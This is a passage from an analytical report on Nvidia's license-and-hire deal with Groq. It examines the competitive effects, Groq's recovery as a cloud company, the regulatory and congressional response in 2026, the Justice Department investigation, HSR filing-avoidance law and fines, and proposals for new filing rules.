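The best reply to the critics is that Nvidia can supply Groq's design to far more customers. On March 16, 2026, less than twelve weeks after the deal, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, a liquid-cooled rack of LPUs that works alongside its newest GPUs. In August it said that Vera Rubin, the computing platform that includes the LPX, was in full production. Because the platform includes much more than the LPX, that announcement does not show how many LPUs Nvidia is making.

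Groq could not have matched Nvidia's manufacturing capacity. By April 2026 Nvidia had committed $119 billion to manufacturing, supplies and production capacity, whereas Groq had raised about $3.3 billion from investors since its founding. Groq's cloud business has a target of 200 megawatts for 2027, a fifteenth of the capacity that OpenAI agreed to take from Nvidia. Groq might have sold chips to OpenAI for use in other companies' data centers, but it would still have needed to have them manufactured.

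CBINEWS points out that other cloud operators could in principle buy the LPX and offer LPU-based services that compete with GroqCloud. Customers who want fast inference would benefit from having several clouds to choose from, although all of them would depend on Nvidia for new LPUs.

But the speed of the launch also helps the critics. A new processor usually takes years to design, so much of the work on this one was probably done before the deal. If so, the competition lost was more than a distant possibility, because Groq may have been close to releasing a new chip of its own, though perhaps in much smaller numbers.

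The benefit of scale also does not explain why Nvidia needed to hire nearly everyone at Groq. A license alone would have let it manufacture the design. Nvidia can argue that the engineers' knowledge made the quick launch possible, and the speed of the launch supports this. But it could have hired fewer of them, or paid Groq to help while Groq continued to develop chips for others. Either approach might have been slower, but would have left Groq a stronger competitor.

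### Groq after the deal

Groq kept operating after the deal. In June 2026 it confirmed a $650 million fundraising to rebuild itself as an inference cloud (Dina, 2026, *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). Groq said GroqCloud served five million developers from 13 data centers. In August it raised another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its value before the deal. PYMNTS's *Groq Raises $350 Million to Fund AI Inference Goals* (2026) called this a Series A, the usual name for a startup's first large funding round, although Groq was ten years old.

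By November Groq was seeking a valuation of $8 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Groq will seine Bewertung auf 8 Mrd. Dollar mehr als verdoppeln* (Seyfferth, 2026). That would be more than investors valued it at before Nvidia licensed its technology and hired most of its staff. The figure was only what Groq hoped to get, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the deal left an empty shell.

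Groq is recovering as a cloud company, though. It planned to spend the money from June on expanding its inference capacity, and to get some of that capacity from Nvidia's LPX. Nvidia also invested in the August round, according to *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (Dina, 2026). Groq is therefore becoming a customer of a former competitor that is also one of its investors.

This makes Groq's survival a weaker defense than it first appears. GroqCloud gives customers another place to run AI models, and it may compete hard with other clouds on price and speed. But it puts much less pressure on Nvidia's chip prices than an independent Groq selling its own new designs would. Groq still owns its technology and could return to chip design, but it would have to rebuild its engineering team. If Groq licensed the technology to a second chipmaker and that company released its own LPU,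 that would be better evidence that the technology is still open to others.

### The remaining rivals

Groq was one of several challengers to Nvidia. Techzine lists Cerebras, SambaNova and smaller startups, along with AMD, which also makes GPUs, and Google, which has its own chips. Google and AMD have far more money than Groq ever had, so Nvidia would still face serious competitors even if Groq had disappeared.

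The startups are better substitutes for Nvidia in some uses than in others. Techzine doubts that any of them can break into training, where the largest AI companies buy GPUs in bulk from Nvidia and, to a much lesser extent, AMD. Their best opportunity is therefore inference, where Nvidia has now added Groq's technology to its own. Techzine also mentions Intel's plan to buy SambaNova, which might have strengthened a rival to Nvidia but would have left one fewer independent startup.

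Nvidia's results since the deal show no obvious pressure from these rivals. In the quarter to July 2026, its revenue was 106 percent higher than a year earlier, and its gross margin had risen from about 72 to 75 percent. The revenue growth does not prove that Nvidia gained market share, because its competitors may have grown too. The higher margin is better evidence of weak competition, since strong competition would normally lower it, but demand for AI chips has been so high that Nvidia and its rivals could all raise prices.

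Nvidia defends the deal as good for consumers and a reward for entrepreneurs. It told Reuters that the Groq story was an example of "the American system working as designed" (*DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The deal clearly rewarded Groq's founders and investors. Consumers get quicker access to more LPUs, but they lose any chips that an independent Groq might have sold in competition with Nvidia's.

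## How regulators and Congress responded in 2026

Three weeks after Nvidia and Groq announced their deal, FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against using "creative deal structures" to avoid merger filings. Meador told a California conference on January 15 that the agency could examine unreported talent deals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on Bloomberg Television that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they are not a way around merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Torys quotes Ferguson as saying the FTC might issue guidance "in the coming months".

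On February 4, Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department, calling the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals "de facto mergers" and urging the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. Their most vivid evidence was an investor's comparison of Scale AI to a "gutted fish" after Meta's investment. For the Groq deal, which was only six weeks old, they relied on Nvidia's dominance in training chips and a forecast of growing demand for inference.

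Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on March 19. In the letter, published by Warren's office, they asked why Nvidia had not bought Groq and whether it had chosen the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They also asked what share of Groq's workforce Nvidia was hiring and whether other companies would still be able to license the LPU design. They requested answers by April 3.

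The senators added a national security argument. They wrote that China is promoting open standards among its chipmakers and could eventually build better AI chips because it encourages competition. They conceded that export controls currently prevent China from making enough leading-edge chips to compete with Nvidia. Their argument therefore concerns the long run. In the short run, Nvidia's ability to produce LPUs in volume may help the United States more than Groq's independence would have.

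In a public response quoted by the news site Catenaa, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company "did not acquire Groq, which continues to be a separate and independent ...". The spokesperson said Nvidia had bought a non-exclusive license and hired engineers, but did not explain why the deal took that form. As members of the minority, the senators could not compel a fuller answer.

The FTC and DOJ formally raised the issue on March 25 in their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). A federal court in Texas had struck down the FTC's new, longer merger-filing form in February, and the agencies sought comment on what should replace it. They also noted an "uptick" in unreported deals that had "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". Some of these deals combined licenses with acquihires and left the startup "intact but not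 competitively viable". The agencies asked whether the current HSR rules "adequately capture" such deals, and said they were considering changes to the regulations as well as to the form.

A day later the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026). Torys reports that Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has called them a "red flag". These remarks show how officials view such deals in general, but a case against Nvidia would need evidence of why Nvidia structured its deal this way.

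### The Justice Department investigation

The Justice Department began investigating the Groq deal shortly after the companies announced it in December. The New York Times disclosed the investigation on September 9, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny and has sent the company a formal request for information. It could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal.

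Nvidia has publicly defended the deal as good for entrepreneurs and consumers. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this defense does not address whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid review.

The government could argue that the companies should have notified the agencies before closing, or that the deal reduced competition in violation of Section 7 of the Clayton Act. The Times report suggests that the department is concentrating on notification, because a failure to file carries a fine and a violation of Section 7 does not. But the same documents could support either case, and the department does not have to choose at this stage.

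### Whether Nvidia and Groq should have filed

To win a notification case under the avoidance rule, the government would have to prove both that the companies structured the deal to avoid filing and that the deal was in substance a reportable acquisition.

A July 2026 settlement shows what kind of evidence can prove purpose. Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart devices, had bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million, just under the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time. It also agreed to invest $25 million in non-voting shares of Genesis. The FTC alleged that the investment was part of the purchase price, making the total $140 million.

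Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) reports that after Edwards raised a concern about HSR filing, JC Medical's chief executive suggested that a separate investment in Genesis could make up the difference in price. Edwards later described the arrangement in an email as "below the threshold! Intentional". The two companies paid $12 million, the largest penalty ever for failing to file.

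In Nvidia's case, the equivalent evidence would be a draft plan to buy Groq that the companies abandoned after advice about merger review, or a board presentation that listed avoiding review as a benefit. How the companies set the price would also matter. Groq's shareholders reportedly received payments based on a $20 billion valuation of the whole company, which would fit a purchase price relabeled as a license fee. Proskauer, another law firm, cites an FTC staff opinion that splitting a price between voting and non-voting shares to escape filing violates the avoidance rule. Splitting it between a license and pay packages is similar, but the staff opinion does not cover it.

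The substance of the deal would be harder to prove. Edwards had bought a company, and the dispute was only about how much it had paid. Nvidia bought no shares and Groq still owns its technology, so the government would have to show that Nvidia nevertheless acquired Groq's chip business. It could cite the roughly 90 percent of employees who reportedly moved and Nvidia's accounts, which attribute much of the deal's value to those employees. The license terms could be decisive. If they limit Groq's freedom to license its technology to other chipmakers, or give Nvidia control over improvements, the license may be exclusive in practice despite being called non-exclusive.

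Nvidia can answer that FTC staff have long treated non-exclusive licenses and hiring as outside the HSR Act. It can also argue that it could hardly have been certain in December 2025 that the agencies' rules captured these deals, since the FTC and the Justice Department were still requesting comment on that question in March 2026. The agencies could reply that the avoidance rule exists for deals that the specific rules miss. Courts have given little guidance on the avoidance rule's scope. Cooley counts only two penalty cases under it this century, one against Edwards and Genesis and the other against Canon and Toshiba, and all four companies settled.

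Nvidia would also need a convincing commercial reason for structuring the deal this way. Wanting to retain engineers would be a stronger reason than wanting to move quickly, especially if documents from before the deal mention retention.

### What a fine would amount to

The maximum fine for failing to file is $53,088 a day for each company. It normally rises with inflation each year, but the 2025 government shutdown left no October price data to calculate the increase. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget director therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

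A year-long violation would cost Nvidia at most $19.4 million (365 days at $53,088 a day), or about 0.11 percent of the $17 billion price. At its sales rate in the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia takes in that much revenue in less than half an hour. If Groq also had to pay the maximum, the total would be $38.8 million.

Companies usually pay less than the maximum. The government counted 721 days of violation by Edwards and Genesis, which together paid about 16 percent of the roughly $77 million they could have owed. National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026) puts Edwards's share at about $13,870 a day. At that rate, a year in violation would cost Nvidia about $5 million. Canon and Toshiba each paid around three quarters of the maximum, which would be about $14.5 million for Nvidia over the same period.

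The fine depends on how long a violation lasts, not on the size of the deal, so it deters violations in small deals much more than in large ones. Edwards and Genesis paid almost 9 percent of the value of their deal, which the FTC put at $140 million. Canon and Toshiba paid less than 0.1 percent of the price of their $6.1 billion deal. A violation by Nvidia would have to last almost nine years for the maximum fine to reach 1 percent of the Groq price.

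A fine this small would not deter a company of Nvidia's size if the structure let it start work with Groq's engineers even a few weeks sooner. Congress could change that by tying the maximum fine to the value of the deal. Until then, the conditions attached to a settlement may matter more than the fine. For five years, Edwards must give the FTC 30 days' notice before buying any interest in a company that sells or is testing the same type of heart valve, even if the purchase is too small to require a filing. A similar condition for Nvidia that covered licenses and group hiring would remove much of the advantage of using the structure again.

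An investigation also exposes a company's internal documents. The FTC appears to have discovered the JC Medical arrangement while investigating Edwards's plan to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's main rival. It won a court order blocking that purchase in January 2026. FTC chairman Ferguson said companies that "try to sneak deals through" should take notice, but the agency might never have found this one if Edwards had not also tried to buy JenaValve.

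### Whether the deal unlawfully reduced competition

In a Section 7 case, the government would have to show that Nvidia acquired stock or assets and that the acquisition may substantially lessen competition in an identifiable market. It would not need to prove that Nvidia meant to avoid review.

Stanciuc expects an antitrust case against Nvidia to be difficult because antitrust law generally looks at whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. This overstates Nvidia's protection. Section 7 covers the purchase of "any part of the assets" of a company, so a buyer can violate it without taking control. Nvidia's better argument is that Groq kept the assets and Nvidia received only permission to use them. Nvidia could not make that argument if it had taken an exclusive license.

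The most useful evidence on competition would concern what Groq was about to do. Its product plans and talks with customers could show whether it was close to selling a new chip in quantity. Customers such as OpenAI could testify about whether Groq's offers had helped them get better terms from Nvidia. Nvidia's own assessments of Groq would also matter, particularly any estimates of how many sales Nvidia stood to lose.

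Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that he was "ready to enforce" if the FTC saw documents showing that a company had made a deal to eliminate a competitive threat. He thought such cases would be hard to identify in AI, because companies more often acquire technology to improve their own products. But he was speaking about the market for language models, which he described as very competitive. Nvidia's high profit margins make it harder to say the same of AI chips.

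Nvidia's quick launch of its own LPU product is good evidence against any claim that it bought Groq's technology to keep it off the market. Nvidia can also point to its remaining competitors and to Groq's survival. The government would reply that a company can develop a rival's product and still weaken competition, because customers can no longer use one supplier to bargain with the other. To win on that argument, it would have to define a market that includes both GPUs and LPUs and show that Groq mattered in it despite its small size.

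If the government won, it would still need an effective remedy. A court could require Nvidia to release Groq's former engineers from any terms that discourage them from leaving. It could also order Nvidia to license its LPU improvements to another chipmaker. Either remedy might restore some competition without unwinding the whole deal.

### New filing rules, case-by-case enforcement or neither

The main argument for new filing rules is that they would let the agencies learn about these deals in time to act. Ferguson told MLex that the FTC had "gotten better about finding out about them early", but that the companies believed they did not have to file at all. He said the agency was studying whether its existing tools were sufficient.

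Such a rule would be difficult to write. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warns that acquihires and non-exclusive licenses are hard to define without requiring many filings for ordinary business. Companies routinely license software and recruit from competitors. The agencies could reduce this problem by requiring a filing only when a deal combines several features, such as a license fee above the HSR threshold and the transfer of most of a startup's technical staff within a few months. Companies could then try to structure deals to fall just outside the definition, so the agencies would still need the avoidance rule.

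The FTC's legal authority is also uncertain. ITIF's *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) argues that the HSR Act covers only voting securities and assets, whereas acquihires "only involve the transfer of labor". This is true of hiring alone, but the deals that worry the agencies also include a license worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A rule that treated the license as an asset when most of the staff moved with it would have a stronger legal basis than a rule about hiring, but it would still depart from the distinction FTC staff have used for years between exclusive and non-exclusive licenses.

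The February court decision is another obstacle, because the judge found that the FTC had not shown that the benefits of its longer form would "reasonably outweigh" the costs. The agency had estimated that the form would raise average preparation time from 37 to 105 hours. The FTC has appealed. A narrow rule for license-and-hire arrangements should be easier to justify because it would affect far fewer companies, but the agency would need evidence that it had been missing harmful deals.

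ITIF, a technology policy think tank, would leave the filing rules as they are. It argues that licensing rarely reduces competition, that technology companies compete widely for workers, and that the agencies can challenge a harmful deal afterwards. It denies that undoing completed deals is a general problem. The Groq investigation gives some reason to doubt that last claim, since the department reportedly thinks it is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

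Hedger (2026) makes a similar case in *Comment for the Record*, written on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses. Hedger describes acquihires as a way to move people out of struggling startups and pay their investors, and notes that 58 percent of US startup founders hope to sell their companies while only 17 percent hope to take them public. Such deals deserve protection if they save work that would otherwise be lost, but Groq, which had recently raised $750 million, was not a struggling startup. Hedger also says that a non-exclusive license does not eliminate its owner as a competitor. That is true of the license alone, but the agencies are worried about what happens when the engineers leave too.

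Case-by-case enforcement would avoid burdening ordinary licenses and hiring. However, the agencies would have to find each license-and-hire deal and then persuade a court to apply laws that no US court has yet applied to such a deal. A ruling in one well-chosen case could resolve much of the uncertainty, but a settlement would leave other companies unsure where the limits are.

Ferguson told MLex that companies "don't need to" use these structures anymore, promising that the FTC would not hold up lawful deals even though it might block illegal ones. If companies believe him, those with harmless deals have less to gain by avoiding review. But the promise offers little to a dominant company that wants a rival's technology and fears that the agencies would find the purchase illegal. Nvidia made its deal with Groq eleven months into the Trump administration, so a friendlier attitude to mergers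 was not enough to persuade it to buy Groq outright.

Congress could settle the question by stating in the HSR Act when a license combined with hiring counts as an acquisition. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections. They take control in January 2027. A new law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But committee majorities can call hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, and WilmerHale expects the new Congress to do both on AI. Committees could therefore require Nvidia to explain why it did not buy Groq, and to produce the documents that Warren and Blumenthal could only request.
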